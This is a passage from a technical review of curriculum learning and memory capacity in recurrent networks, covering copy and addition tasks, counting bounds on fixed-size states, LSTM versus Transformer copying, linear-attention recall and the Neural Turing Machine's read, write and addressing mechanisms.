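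They tested this on adding 9-digit numbers, with one LSTM of 128 cells to read the sum and another to write the answer. With the Teacher's schedules, the network reached 99 per cent accuracy in fewer training steps than with either the combined strategy or an even mix of all lengths. Using the absolute value was crucial to this improvement. The best schedules moved from short numbers to long ones and kept returning to the short ones.

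The Teacher beat the combined strategy mainly by going back to easier examples, but this may not count against the hypothesis. The validation set contained numbers of every length, so a network that forgot short numbers would have scored badly even if it handled 9-digit numbers well. One version of the Teacher also spread a tenth of its examples evenly over all lengths, so the network saw a few long numbers from the start. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) later beat the Teacher on the same addition task with a schedule based on how well the network had mastered each length.

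Forgetting also affects language models. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) compared different orders of training on logical reasoning problems. Training from easy to hard gave the largest gains on hard problems, and training from hard to easy gave the largest gains on easy ones, so models did best on what they had practiced last. An even mixture of difficulties throughout training did better overall than either order.

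### Why an even mixture works so well

An even mixture is the mixed strategy under another name, and it has turned out to be hard to beat. Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, set out to replace hand-made schedules with an algorithm that chooses each batch of training examples. The algorithm treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which a player has to find out by trial which of several slot machines pays best. The payoff is a measure of how much the network has just learned. One such measure, prediction gain, compares the error on an example x before and after training on it:

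```
prediction gain = error on x with the old weights − error on x with the new weights
```

The algorithm divides the gain by the length of the input, so a long example must produce a larger gain than a short one to score as well. The task with the highest gain for its length changes as the network learns, so the algorithm also keeps trying the others.

For repeat copy, Graves and colleagues defined 169 tasks, with string lengths and repeat counts each from 1 to 13. An LSTM trained only on the hardest task learned nothing. The best automatic schedule solved that task about twice as fast as training on an even mixture of the tasks. It used a different measure of progress, based on how much information the network's weights had taken in. The schedule concentrated first on short strings with many repeats and then on long strings with few repeats, and the error also fell on many tasks it had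 rarely chosen.

The even mixture still solved the hardest task, and Graves and colleagues call it a "surprisingly strong benchmark". They suggest that, at any moment, the tasks on which the network is improving fastest produce the strongest training signal, so it learns the tasks roughly in order of difficulty without a schedule. But many examples in the mixture are too easy or too hard to teach the network anything at the time. This could also explain why Zaremba and Sutskever's combined strategy, which devotes more of its examples to the current level of difficulty, often beat the mixed one.

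Two later studies support the idea of a built-in curriculum in Transformers, the networks behind most language models. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves that, on tasks where a model must apply several functions in a row, training on a mixture of short and long chains lets a Transformer learn along the same path as training in stages. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on batches that mixed problems of 5, 15 and 45 steps. Progress on each length led quickly to progress on the next. Transformers can look back at everything they have read, so neither result depends on a fixed-size state, and a mixture can work well even if the hidden state allocation hypothesis is false.

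### Storing more or storing for longer

In Zaremba and Sutskever's copying experiments, the baseline always did worse than the mixed and combined strategies, but in Collier and Beel's it learned the hardest copy task 2.2 times as fast as the next best schedule. The amount to store does not explain the difference, since a string of 65 random digits in the first contains about 216 bits and 32 vectors of 8 bits in the second contain 256. The two networks were also similar in size, with 800 and 768 cells respectively.

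The number of steps between an input and its copy in the output may better explain why the mix helps. In Collier and Beel's task, each vector is about 32 steps from its copy. In Zaremba and Sutskever's, copying a 65-digit string in its original order exceeds the 50-step cutoff for the error signal, so the baseline network gets no signal back to the digits it read. The mixed strategy draws lengths from 1 to 65, and about three quarters of its strings are short enough for the signal to reach the digits. Easy examples may therefore help because the network can learn from them at all, not because of how they fill its state.

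The 50-step cutoff cannot fully explain the combined strategy's advantage over the naive one. The combined strategy was still far better on addition, where a 9-digit sum and its answer take about 37 characters and so fit within the cutoff.

A later experiment, in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026), separated the two factors more cleanly. A recurrent network with a fixed-size state had to read a table and answer a query about it after a long gap. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at chance (0.021). When each batch used a random gap between zero and the maximum, the same network reached 1.000 at the maximum gap. This schedule applies the mixed strategy to the length of the gap. It changes how long the network has to hold the table but not how much it has to store, so the improvement cannot have come from keeping part of the state free. Success still varied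 with the random starting weights, and the shape of the schedule affected how often a network found the solution.

In *Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning*, Irie, Gopalakrishnan and Schmidhuber (2023) removed the cutoff by training a variant of the LSTM with a method that computes the exact gradient over the whole sequence. They used no staged curriculum and mixed all lengths from the start. The network copied binary strings with 100 per cent accuracy on sequences of up to 1,000 steps, half for reading and half for writing. The largest network had 2,048 cells for about 500 bits. Because the network had both ample memory and an exact gradient, the result does not show which matters more.

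### When the order matters at all

Outside memory tasks, the benefit of a curriculum is often small. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers. They scored every image for difficulty and grew the training set over time, starting with the easiest images, the hardest ones, or a random selection. With a normal amount of training, none of these was significantly better than training on all the images throughout. Starting with easy images helped when they cut training from 17,600 steps to 1,760 or 352, or scrambled between 20 and 80 per cent of the labels.

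Wu and colleagues warn against applying their findings to very different tasks, and program execution is one. A harder image does not require the network to hold more in memory over time, so their result is not evidence for or against the hidden state allocation hypothesis. It does raise the question of whether a curriculum improves the final result or only the speed of training. In Zaremba and Sutskever's copying experiments, the differences remained after the networks had stopped improving, so at least there the curriculum affected the final result.

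The findings for language models conflict. *Ladders of Thought* (2026) found that training on reasoning problems from easy to hard beat random order, that hard to easy was worst, and that a schedule that adapted to the model worked best. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, however, found an advantage for even mixing. On mathematical problems, *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) found that when difficulty was measured by the model's own uncertainty, the order changed how fast the training error fell but hardly affected its final value.

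A curriculum may also leave the method that a model learns unchanged. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained models to follow sequences of rearrangements, first short ones and then longer ones. The models could learn either a method that works on longer sequences or a shortcut that fails on them. The researchers hoped this order would steer the models away from the shortcut, but it had no obvious effect.

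*Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) examined which kinds of difficulty benefit from an easy-to-hard order. On tasks that transform a sequence, such as reversing it, this order did better in 18 of 30 conditions overall and in 21 of 30 on the hardest level. It often helped when harder problems meant more input. Its overall results were weakest when harder problems meant a more complicated procedure, though they improved on the hardest level. In the learning-to-execute task, length is closer to the amount of input, and nesting is closer to the complexity of the procedure. Starting easy should therefore help more reliably with longer numbers than with deeper nesting. Zaremba and Sutskever's program experiments cannot confirm this, because their three curricula always varied both settings.

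## How much a fixed-size state can store

Zaremba and Sutskever's LSTM copied strings well or badly depending on its training schedule, even though its state size stayed the same. The size of a network's state limits what it can copy, however well it is trained, and a counting argument gives that limit.

### The counting bound

Suppose a network has to copy n random symbols from an alphabet of k symbols. There are k^n possible strings. Once the network has finished reading, everything it writes follows from its state. If two strings leave it in the same state, it gives both the same output, and at least one copy is wrong. The network therefore needs a different state for every string:

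```
bits needed = log2(k^n) = n × log2(k)
```

There are eight possible strings of three binary symbols, so storing one takes 3 bits. The longest strings in the 2014 copy task have 65 decimal digits. Each digit takes about 3.32 bits, so storing the whole string takes about 216 bits.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turn this into a bound on accuracy. Each state leads to only one output, so the network can copy at most as many strings as it has states:

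```
share of strings copied correctly ≤ number of possible states / k^n
```

Each missing bit halves the maximum share of strings the network can copy, so a state that is 10 bits too small copies at most about one string in 1,000. More computation per step does not help, and neither do more weights, because the weights are the same for every string. The bound applies to sequence accuracy on random strings. A network that stored 32 of 65 digits and guessed the rest would reach a character accuracy of about 54 per cent. Ordinary text takes fewer bits because it is partly predictable.

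A larger state fixes a failed copy only if the state was too small to store the string. A copy can also fail because training did not find a way to use the state's capacity, or because the network stores strings reliably at the lengths it trained on but fails on longer ones.

### Room in the 2014 network

Storing 216 bits in 800 cells takes 0.27 bits per cell. A cell normally holds a 32-bit number, so in theory the network had more than 100 times the capacity it needed. But no trained network uses every bit, so other LSTMs that did learn to copy are a better comparison. Collier and Beel's network solved a task that required 0.33 bits per cell, and Irie and colleagues' LSTM variant copied perfectly at 0.24.

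Changes such as mixing sequence lengths or reversing the input helped the 2014 network copy without enlarging its state, so learning limited its copying more than storage did.

Irie and colleagues also tested the effect of cutting off the error signal, as Zaremba and Sutskever did after 50 steps. They trained a network with 512 recurrent units to play a three-dimensional game that requires memory and lasts about 1,000 steps. The network scored 15.8 with the signal cut off after 10 steps and 40.2 with the exact signal. With a cutoff of 100 steps, the scores were 45.6 and 54.8 respectively. In a game of about 100 steps, a cutoff of 50 steps made almost no difference. The state was the same size throughout, so the difference in the longer game came from training.

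### Bits per weight and numbers per unit

Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured both how much the weights can store about a task and how much the units can store about the current input.

To measure the weights, they gave random binary inputs random yes-or-no labels, so that a network could only memorize them. If the network gets a share p of b labels right, it has stored this much:

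```
bits stored = b × (1 + p × log2(p) + (1 − p) × log2(1 − p))
```

"Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks" (2016) measured how much networks can store in their weights by training them to memorise random binary labels. On this measure, guessing counts as zero bits, and 90 per cent accuracy on 1,000 labels counts as 531 bits. Every kind of recurrent network tested stored between 3 and 6 bits per weight, and about 5 on average. At that rate, the 2.5 million weights of the LSTM in "Learning to Execute" (2014) could hold about 12 million bits about its task, such as a table of sums. The string in the copying task is new each time, so the network has to hold it in its state rather than its weights.

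To measure how much each unit can store, Collins and colleagues showed a network one vector of random real numbers and asked for it back some steps later. With 64 numbers, networks with at least 64 units per layer returned the vector almost perfectly, and smaller ones did not. This held for every network design they tested, so each unit stores about one real number. The test does not measure how many bits that number is worth. If each unit held just one decimal digit, 65 units would be enough to store the longest digit strings tested in 2014.

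In a copy task, new inputs keep arriving and can disturb what the network has stored. *Memory Determines Learning Direction* (2025) studies this for state-space models, a family of recurrent networks whose state update is linear. For each delay, it scores how well a weighted sum of the state's values recovers the input from that many steps back, with 1 for perfect recovery. The scores for all delays add up to at most the number of values in the state. A state of 100 numbers could recover the last 100 inputs perfectly, or the last 200 with a score of 0.5 each.

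Collins and colleagues concluded that input memory was not the practical limit. An LSTM uses many of its weights for gates, so it has fewer units than a plain RNN with the same number of weights. If having too few units for remembering had been the limit, the plain RNN would have performed better, but it did not. The plain RNN was also much harder to train. On sums written out as characters, much like the 2014 addition task, it was still improving after more than 2,400 rounds of tuning, each a full training run. But apart from the test of the units, none of their tasks required a network to repeat a long input exactly, so the conclusion may not extend to long copies.

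### Counting with finite precision

A single number with unlimited precision could hold an entire string in its decimal places. A famous proof that RNNs can do any computation a computer can do relies on this, as *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) points out. The proof stores a stack in one number g, and adding a zero to the stack changes g to g/4 + 1/4. A 32-bit number runs out of precision after about 15 such steps. Training is also unlikely to find weights exact enough for the method.

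Counting is a more robust way to use a number. An LSTM can use a cell as a counter by fully opening its input and forget gates and adding 1 or −1. The gates are easy to hold fully open, and the cell's value can grow well beyond 1. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, cannot count this way. One gate sets how much of the old value it keeps and how much of the new one it admits, and these shares add up to 1, so its values stay between −1 and 1.

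Weiss and colleagues trained networks of 10 units to recognize strings made of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM was right up to n = 256. The GRU failed within the training range, also accepting strings with one b too many when n was above 38. Counting to 1,000 takes only about 10 bits, so both networks had enough room. The LSTM failed at greater lengths because its gates did not open or close completely. For example, if each a adds 0.99 to the counter and each b subtracts 0.98, the counter ends at 1 instead of 0 after 100 of each.

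Even a perfect counter stops at 2^24, or about 16.8 million, if it is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, because adding 1 no longer changes the value. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that, with finite precision, GRUs are exactly as powerful as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states. The proof also covers a plain RNN without a squashing function, which Weiss and colleagues had said could count without limit. The two papers seem to differ on whether the counter's range is finite.

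### Copying against Transformers

A Transformer stores a vector for every input symbol, so its memory grows with the input and the counting bound does not limit it. Jelassi and colleagues compared Transformers with two fixed-state models on copying random strings of letters. One was Mamba, a state-space model with about 160 million parameters, the same as the Transformers. The other was an LSTM with about 40 million, the largest they managed to train.

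On strings of up to 300 letters, the Transformers learned from about a hundredth of the examples that Mamba needed, and the LSTM did not learn the task at all. The LSTM did learn it on strings of up to 30 letters, but needed 100 times as many examples as a Transformer. Its state had 8,192 numbers, enough to store the roughly 1,410 bits in 300 letters, so it failed on long strings because it did not learn to use the capacity it had.

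Jelassi and colleagues then trained all the models on strings of up to 50 letters until they made no mistakes, and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Sequence accuracy for Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost as soon as the strings were longer than those in training. Storing one more letter takes less than 5 more bits, so a lack of storage cannot explain the sudden drop. Sequence accuracy exaggerates the drop somewhat, because one wrong letter makes the whole string count as wrong. The Transformers declined more gradually, and one with a modified way of marking positions was nearly perfect up to 1,000 letters.

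The Transformers had learned to search the input for the last few letters they had written and write the letter that came next. When Jelassi and colleagues put the same run of letters twice in a string, accuracy held for runs of up to four letters and began to fall at five. A fixed-state model cannot search the input again, so it has to store everything it might be asked for.

Two further tests differed only in this memory demand. In both, a model received a string and a short key and had to write the letters that followed the key in the string. When the key came at the end, the model had to store the entire string, and the fixed-state models did poorly on strings longer than the training length of 30. When the key came at the beginning, they could look for it as they read, and they handled longer strings perfectly.

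Large language models showed the same gap. Jelassi and colleagues gave pretrained models a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. When the book had 70 or more entries, a Transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba with 2.8 billion, although Mamba models are slightly better at predicting text. The largest Mamba also failed to copy any 300-token passage of shuffled words (a token is a word or piece of a word). Jelassi and colleagues note that the large models' states had enough bits to store the text, even though the failure on shuffled text, which is harder to compress, suggests a lack of room.

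### Thousands of tokens in a linear RNN

Fixed-state models are attractive for long inputs because they store little. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes for one layer of a language model with 7 billion parameters. For an input of about 32,000 tokens, full attention stores 268 million numbers, while the paper's recurrent layer stores 0.55 million at any input length.

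Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured how much such a layer can hold. Linear attention is a recurrent network whose state S is a matrix. It stores a value v under a key k by adding their product, and reads with a query q:

```
write:  S_t = S_(t-1) + k v^T
read:   output = S_t^T q = sum over all stored pairs of (q · k_i) × v_i
```

If the query matches one key and is at right angles to all the others, the output is exactly the value stored under that key. As the state stores more pairs, their keys overlap and the values start to mix, so accuracy falls gradually instead of dropping at a fixed limit.

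In their copying test, a single layer with S numbers in its state reproduced about S/30 random tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096. Each token carries 12 bits, so the layer held about 0.4 bits per number. In a related recall test, the number of stored pairs that networks retrieved also grew in proportion to the size of the state. Increasing the number of weights from 0.27 million to 4.4 million while keeping the state the same size made little difference, as the counting bound suggests.

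The table compares this load with those in the other copying experiments. The state size includes every number in the state, which is two per cell for an LSTM.

| Experiment | Bits to store | Numbers in the state | Bits per number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dobson and Ragni, length-preserving RNN, 10 symbols after 250 steps | 30 | 2,160 | 0.01 | Not learned |
| Zaremba and Sutskever, LSTM, 65 digits | 216 | 1,600 | 0.13 | Depended on the training schedule |
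| Jelassi and colleagues, LSTM, 300 letters | 1,410 | 8,192 | 0.17 | Not learned |
| Irie and colleagues, LSTM variant, 500 binary digits | 500 | 2,048 | 0.24 | Copied perfectly |
| Lindqvist and Orvieto, one layer of linear attention | about 410 | 1,024 | 0.4 | About the most it could copy |

Different designs need not have the same capacity, but the networks that failed had less to store per number than the ones that succeeded.

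Ordinary language training leaves much of this capacity unused. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained language models of about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of text. One was a Transformer with the usual softmax attention, and another was DeltaNet, a linear RNN that partly erases what it has stored under a key before writing a new value there. With teacher forcing, the Transformer copied passages of 2,048 tokens with 95.4 per cent accuracy and DeltaNet with 56 per cent. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet scored about 50 per cent, roughly what it scored without having seen the passage. After extra training on copying, the same DeltaNet, with its state size unchanged, reached 99.8 per cent.

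Beyond 4,096 tokens, the retrained DeltaNet's score declined, reaching 62 per cent at 16,384. The retrained Transformer fell to 3 per cent at 8,192, so a model that stores every token can still fail at lengths it has not trained on. Further training on passages of up to 16,384 tokens raised DeltaNet's score to 98 per cent at that length. Its earlier decline was therefore due to a lack of training on longer passages, not a lack of storage capacity.

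Language training does not teach copying, probably because copying seldom helps to predict text. In one sample, only 1.7 per cent of tokens completed a rare pair of tokens that had appeared earlier in the same text. Lindqvist and Orvieto added repeated sentences to the last fifth of training and gave more weight to tokens that are easier to predict from a long context. Accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points across four linear designs, while general text prediction became slightly worse. Training on copying alone did more harm, reducing DeltaNet's accuracy on text it had not seen before from 49.4 to 22.4 per cent.

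Enlarging a model's state may achieve little if training does not use the state's existing capacity. *On Memory* (2025) tested this in world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change. Enlarging the state of a state-space model from 512 to 2,048 made its predicted images slightly more accurate 20 steps ahead, but less accurate 10 and 50 steps ahead. *StateX* (2025) instead enlarges the state of linear RNNs after training to improve their recall.

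### Temporal rank

Dobson and Ragni's argument that inputs merge inside the state could also explain unused room. To measure the merging, they count how many independent directions of the state respond to the inputs read so far. They build a matrix that records how much a small change to each past input would change the current state. Its rank, the number of independent directions, cannot exceed the size of the state. They also compute the stable rank, which gives little weight to directions that barely respond:

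```
stable rank = (s_1² + s_2² + s_3² + ...) / s_1²
```

Here s_1, s_2 and so on are the strengths of the directions, from strongest to weakest. Four directions of equal strength give a stable rank of 4. If three of them are a tenth as strong as the first, the stable rank is 1.03, and changes to different inputs move the state in almost the same direction.

In networks with 200 units, the stable rank of both a plain RNN and a length-preserving RNN levelled off within 100 steps, far below 200. In the length-preserving network, early inputs still affected the state about as strongly as recent ones, but their effects increasingly overlapped.

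Dobson and Ragni gave every network eight units for each step of the sequence, so all of them had enough capacity. The copy task needed only 30 bits, and the adding task only two numbers and their sum. Yet on both tasks, only the shifting network succeeded. Before training, its stable rank grew with the length of the sequence.

However, a high stable rank is not enough for success. Of the nonlinear functions Dobson and Ragni tried in the shifting network, tanh gave the highest stable rank before training, but the network with tanh failed the adding task. They suggest that numerical precision or unstable training may be responsible. They did not test an LSTM, and they leave open how gates affect the rank.

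## The Neural Turing Machine

The network that passed Dobson and Ragni's tests moves each input into its own slot by a fixed rule. A Neural Turing Machine also has slots, but it learns which ones to write to and read from. It joins a neural network to an external memory, a matrix of numbers outside the network's own state. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) tested it on five tasks that require storage, including copying, which Zaremba and Sutskever had also used to test their LSTM.

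### Three papers in six days

Zaremba and Sutskever posted *Learning to Execute* on 17 October 2014, and Graves and colleagues posted their paper on the Neural Turing Machine on 20 October. *Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014), first submitted on 15 October, describes a network that stores each sentence it reads in a separate slot and looks up the relevant ones to answer a question.

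Zaremba and Sutskever's trouble with copying looks like a good reason to build a network with a separate memory, but their published paper cannot have prompted the Neural Turing Machine. The two papers appeared three days apart, which is too little time to design, train and write up a new architecture. Graves and colleagues cite Sutskever's translation system but not "Learning to Execute". The final version of "Learning to Execute", from February 2015, cites neither the Neural Turing Machine nor the work on attention for translation.

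The two groups were in contact. Zaremba and Sutskever write that some of their code came from a repository at Google DeepMind, where Graves and colleagues worked. Graves and colleagues thank Sutskever for his insights. Ideas may have passed between them in conversation, though neither paper mentions this.

Computer programs rely on elementary operations, branching and external memory, and Graves and colleagues argued that machine learning had largely neglected the last two. They also cited a 1988 objection by the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn that neural networks could not bind a value to a variable. Executing a program requires this binding when the program sets `j=8584` and uses `j` three lines later.

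"Learning to Execute" influenced later work on external memory. The final version of the memory networks paper, from November 2015, cites the copying task in "Learning to Execute" as evidence that RNNs "are known to have difficulty in performing memorization". The first version came out two days before "Learning to Execute", so Weston and colleagues probably added the citation in a revision. They blame the RNNs' memory, which they say is too small and not divided into compartments. Size is a doubtful explanation for the 2014 LSTM, whose state had more than enough capacity, but an external memory does provide compartments.

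The Neural Turing Machine also influenced Zaremba and Sutskever's later work. In *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines* (2015), they built a variant of the machine and trained it with a curriculum based on their 2014 findings. The curriculum always included some examples of the hardest kind. The copying results in "Learning to Execute" helped others to justify external memory, but there is no evidence that they led to the Neural Turing Machine.

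### Reading and writing with a weighting

A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, has a simple control unit that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The Neural Turing Machine replaces the control unit with a neural network, called the controller, and the tape with a matrix M. In most of the experiments, M had 128 rows, called locations, with 20 numbers in each.

A Turing machine reads one cell of its tape at a time. A network could not easily learn to do the same by gradient descent, because a tiny change in the network's weights would either leave it reading the same cell or switch it to a different cell. Graves and colleagues therefore made reading and writing blurry. At each step, the controller produces a weighting w, which gives every location a share between 0 and 1, with the shares adding up to 1. The part of the controller's output that sets one weighting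 is called a head, and a machine has at least one head for reading and one for writing.

To read, the machine takes the weighted average of all the rows. To write, it first erases and then adds:

```
read:    r      = sum over i of w(i) × M(i)
erase:   M'(i)  = M(i) × (1 − w(i) × e)
add:     M''(i) = M'(i) + w(i) × a
```

Here M(i) is row i. The controller also produces the erase vector e, whose numbers lie between 0 and 1, and the add vector a. The multiplications work element by element, so the machine can replace some of the numbers in a row and leave the others unchanged.

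Suppose one number in a row is 0.7 and the machine has to replace it with 0.2, using e = 1 and a = 0.2. If the weight on that row is 1, the result is exactly 0.2. If the weight is 0.97, the result is 0.7 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.97, or 0.215. If the weight is 0, the number stays at 0.7.

Graves and colleagues modelled the write on the gates of the LSTM. The factor 1 − w(i) × e acts as the forget gate, and w(i) × a acts as the input gate and the candidate value. A row with a weighting of zero keeps its contents, and its error signal passes back unchanged. The LSTM computes a separate gate for every cell, each with its own weights, whereas the Neural Turing Machine computes one erase vector and one add vector and uses the weighting to determine which rows they affect.

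The controller can be an LSTM or a feedforward network. A feedforward controller has no state of its own, so it must use the memory matrix to carry information from one step to the next. This makes its method easier to see but limits what the machine can do in a single step. With one read head, the controller receives only one stored vector at a time, so combining two stored vectors requires either a second read head or a controller that can store the first vector while it reads the second.

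### How a head finds its location

Programs need to find stored values in two ways. In content-based addressing, the network uses part of a stored value to find the memory row that resembles it. But in arithmetic, a variable can have any value, so a program can't find it by its contents. Graves and colleagues give the example of multiplying x by y. The procedure has to work for any two numbers, so it must find them by their location in memory, which is called location-based addressing.

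A head combines the two methods in four steps:

```
content match:  c(i) = exp(β × K(k, M(i))) / sum over j of exp(β × K(k, M(j)))
gate:           b(i) = g × c(i) + (1 − g) × w_old(i)
shift:          s(i) = sum over j of b(j) × q(i − j)
sharpen:        w(i) = s(i)^γ / sum over j of s(j)^γ
```

For the content match, the controller produces a key k, which is a vector as long as a row. K is the cosine similarity between the key and a row, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The number β sets how strongly the head favors the best match. If one of 128 rows matches the key exactly and the other 127 have a similarity of 0, the matching row gets only 2 per cent of the weight when β = 1 but more than 99 per cent when β = 10.

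The gate g, between 0 and 1, mixes the result with w_old, the head's weighting from the previous step. When g is 1, the head uses only the content match, and when g is 0, it starts from its previous weighting.

The shift moves the weighting along the memory. The controller gives a weight q to each allowed move, for example −1, 0 and +1. The locations form a ring, so in a memory of 128 locations, a move of +1 from location 127 leads to location 0. Graves and colleagues also tried a version in which the controller produces a single number for the size of the shift. If that number is 6.7, a move of six places gets a weight of 0.3 and a move of seven places gets a weight of 0.7.

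Sharpening raises every weight to a power γ of at least 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1. This makes large weights larger and small ones smaller.

Together, these steps let a head jump to a row by its contents, jump to a row and then move to its neighbor, or move from its last position without using the contents. Graves and colleagues found that a built-in way to move by location was essential for some kinds of generalization, although content-based addressing would be enough in principle, because a row could include its own address in its contents.

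### One step worked through

For example, suppose a memory has four locations, 0 to 3, and the head is entirely on location 1. The controller sets g = 0, so the shift starts from this weighting. It gives the moves −1, 0 and +1 weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which shifts most of the weighting one step forward. With γ = 2, the weighting changes as follows.

| | Location 0 | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 |
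|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After the shift | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Squared | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Divided by the sum, 0.66 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.970 | 0 |

A read at this point returns 97 per cent of row 2 mixed with 1.5 per cent each of rows 0 and 1.

Without sharpening, the blur would build up. If the head made the same move 20 times in a long memory, only 0.8^20, or about 1 per cent, of its weight would be at the location 20 places on. The weighting would be centered only 14 places on, with the weight spread around that point. With sharpening, a second step puts 0.962 of the weight on location 3, and the share at the intended location stays close to 0.96 after that. A network that works through a long list needs to sharpen its weighting as it goes, because otherwise the head would soon read the wrong rows.

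### Copying far beyond the training length

Each training sequence in the copy task had 1 to 20 random 8-bit vectors followed by an end marker. The network received no input while it wrote its output, so it had to recall the whole sequence. Teacher forcing, which raised the scores in "Learning to Execute", therefore did not affect these results.

Graves and colleagues compared a Neural Turing Machine with each type of controller against a three-layer LSTM with 256 cells per layer. Both versions of the machine learned much faster than the LSTM and ended with a lower error. After training on sequences of up to 20 vectors, the machine reproduced sequences of 10, 20, 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. At 120 vectors, it made a few more errors in single bits and wrote one vector twice. The repeated vector pushed every later one back by one place, which counts as a large error even though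 the network had stored most of the sequence correctly.

The LSTM was almost perfect up to 20 vectors and quickly got worse after that. As sequences became longer, it also got fewer of the vectors at the start right. The counting bound does not explain these errors, because a sequence of 21 vectors contains only 168 bits and the LSTM's state held 1,536 numbers, not far below the 2,560 in the Neural Turing Machine's memory.

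To see how the machine copied, Graves and colleagues plotted its weightings at every step. While the machine read the sequence, its write head was focused on a single location and moved one place at each step. When the machine began to write its output, the read head went back to the first of these locations and moved through the same ones in the same order. The vectors it read matched the ones it had added. They summarize the method in pseudocode that amounts to this:

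```
move the head to a start location
until the end marker appears:
    read the next input vector
    write it at the head's location
    move the head forward by one
return the head to the start location
repeat:
    read the vector at the head's location
    output it
    move the head forward by one
```

The Neural Turing Machine copies a list much as a programmer would, using content-based addressing to return to the start and location-based addressing to move along the list.

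The method explains why the machine could handle longer sequences. The instruction to write a vector and move forward is the same for the 5th vector as for the 50th, so a network that has learned it from short sequences has little left to learn about long ones. An LSTM's state has no locations to move between, so the LSTM has to learn how to lay out the whole sequence across its cells. A Neural Turing Machine that stores each vector in a separate row also avoids the reorganization that the hidden state allocation hypothesis describes, since a longer sequence takes up more rows.

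The method fails after 128 vectors, when the rows run out and the head returns to where it started and overwrites the beginning of the sequence. Like an LSTM's memory, the external memory has a fixed size, so the same counting bound applies. Adding rows does not add weights to the heads, but as Zaremba and Sutskever point out, the computation for each access grows in proportion to the size of the memory, because every read and write involves all the locations. Weston and colleagues stored up to 14 million sentences, but their network selected the best-scoring sentences instead of averaging over all of them, and it could use hashing to score only some of the candidates.

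### Counting repetitions

In the repeat copy task, the network had to write the sequence a given number of times, then add an end marker. Graves and colleagues wanted to know whether it could learn to repeat a procedure it had already learned, as a for-loop repeats a line of a program. Sequences had up to 10 vectors and were repeated up to 10 times. Both the machine and the LSTM solved the task at these sizes, but the machine learned faster.

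They then doubled the sequence length and the number of repetitions separately. The LSTM failed in both cases. The Neural Turing Machine copied sequences of 20 vectors ten times almost perfectly. When it had to copy 10 vectors 20 times, it kept repeating the sequence fairly accurately but lost count, and wrote the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh.

Graves and colleagues think the cause is how they supplied the number of repetitions. The network received it as a single value, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. If the rescaling used the training range of 1 to 10, then 10 becomes about 1.6 and 20 becomes about 5.0, more than three times the largest value in training. The machine had learned a loop that it could run for longer than in training, but it had not learned to end the loop reliably.

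### Looking up, estimating and sorting

The other three tasks test different uses of the memory. In associative recall, the network saw a list of 2 to 6 items, each made of three 6-bit vectors, and was then given one of the items and had to output the next one. This requires a pointer from each item to the next, as when a program uses one variable to find another.

The machine's error was close to zero after about 30,000 training sequences, while the LSTM's had not reached zero after a million. The machine with a feedforward controller was also nearly perfect on lists of 12 items, twice the longest in training. With 15 items, its average error was still below 1 bit per sequence, compared with 18 bits for guessing the 18-bit answer.

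The memory weightings suggest how the controller found the item that followed the query. After reading each item, it wrote a compressed summary of the item to a separate row. When the query arrived, it computed the same summary again, used content-based addressing to find the matching row, and moved one row forward to the start of the next item. It then used location-based addressing to step through that item's three vectors.

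The dynamic N-grams task asks whether the network can use its memory to keep statistics. For every training sequence, Graves and colleagues drew a new random table that gives the probability that the next bit is 1 after each of the 32 possible runs of five bits. They generated 200 bits from the table, and the network had to predict each bit from the ones before it. The best possible prediction depends only on two counts for the current run of five bits:

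```
probability that the next bit is 1 = (N1 + 1/2) / (N1 + N0 + 1)
```

N1 and N0 are the number of times a 1 and a 0 have followed that run so far. If the run 00010 has come up three times, followed by 1 twice and by 0 once, the best prediction is 2.5 / 4, or 0.625. A perfect predictor therefore has to keep 64 small counts up to date.

The machine did slightly but significantly better than the LSTM, and neither matched the best possible predictor. When the same run of five bits recurred, the machine read from the same location and wrote to it on the next step, which suggests that it was storing a count there. It made one of its clear mistakes when it read from the wrong location, apparently confusing 01111 with 01101. Graves and colleagues suggest that the LSTM gradually lost information from the start of the sequence. The external memory made the least difference in this task, where an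 approximate count is also nearly as good as an exact one.

In priority sort, the machine read 20 random vectors, each with a priority between −1 and 1, and had to write the 16 with the highest priority in order. Graves and colleagues chose 16 to see whether the machine would use a heap sort, a standard tree-based method. Instead, it appeared to use each vector's priority to determine where in memory to write the vector. A linear function of the priority closely predicted the write locations, and the machine then read those locations in order.

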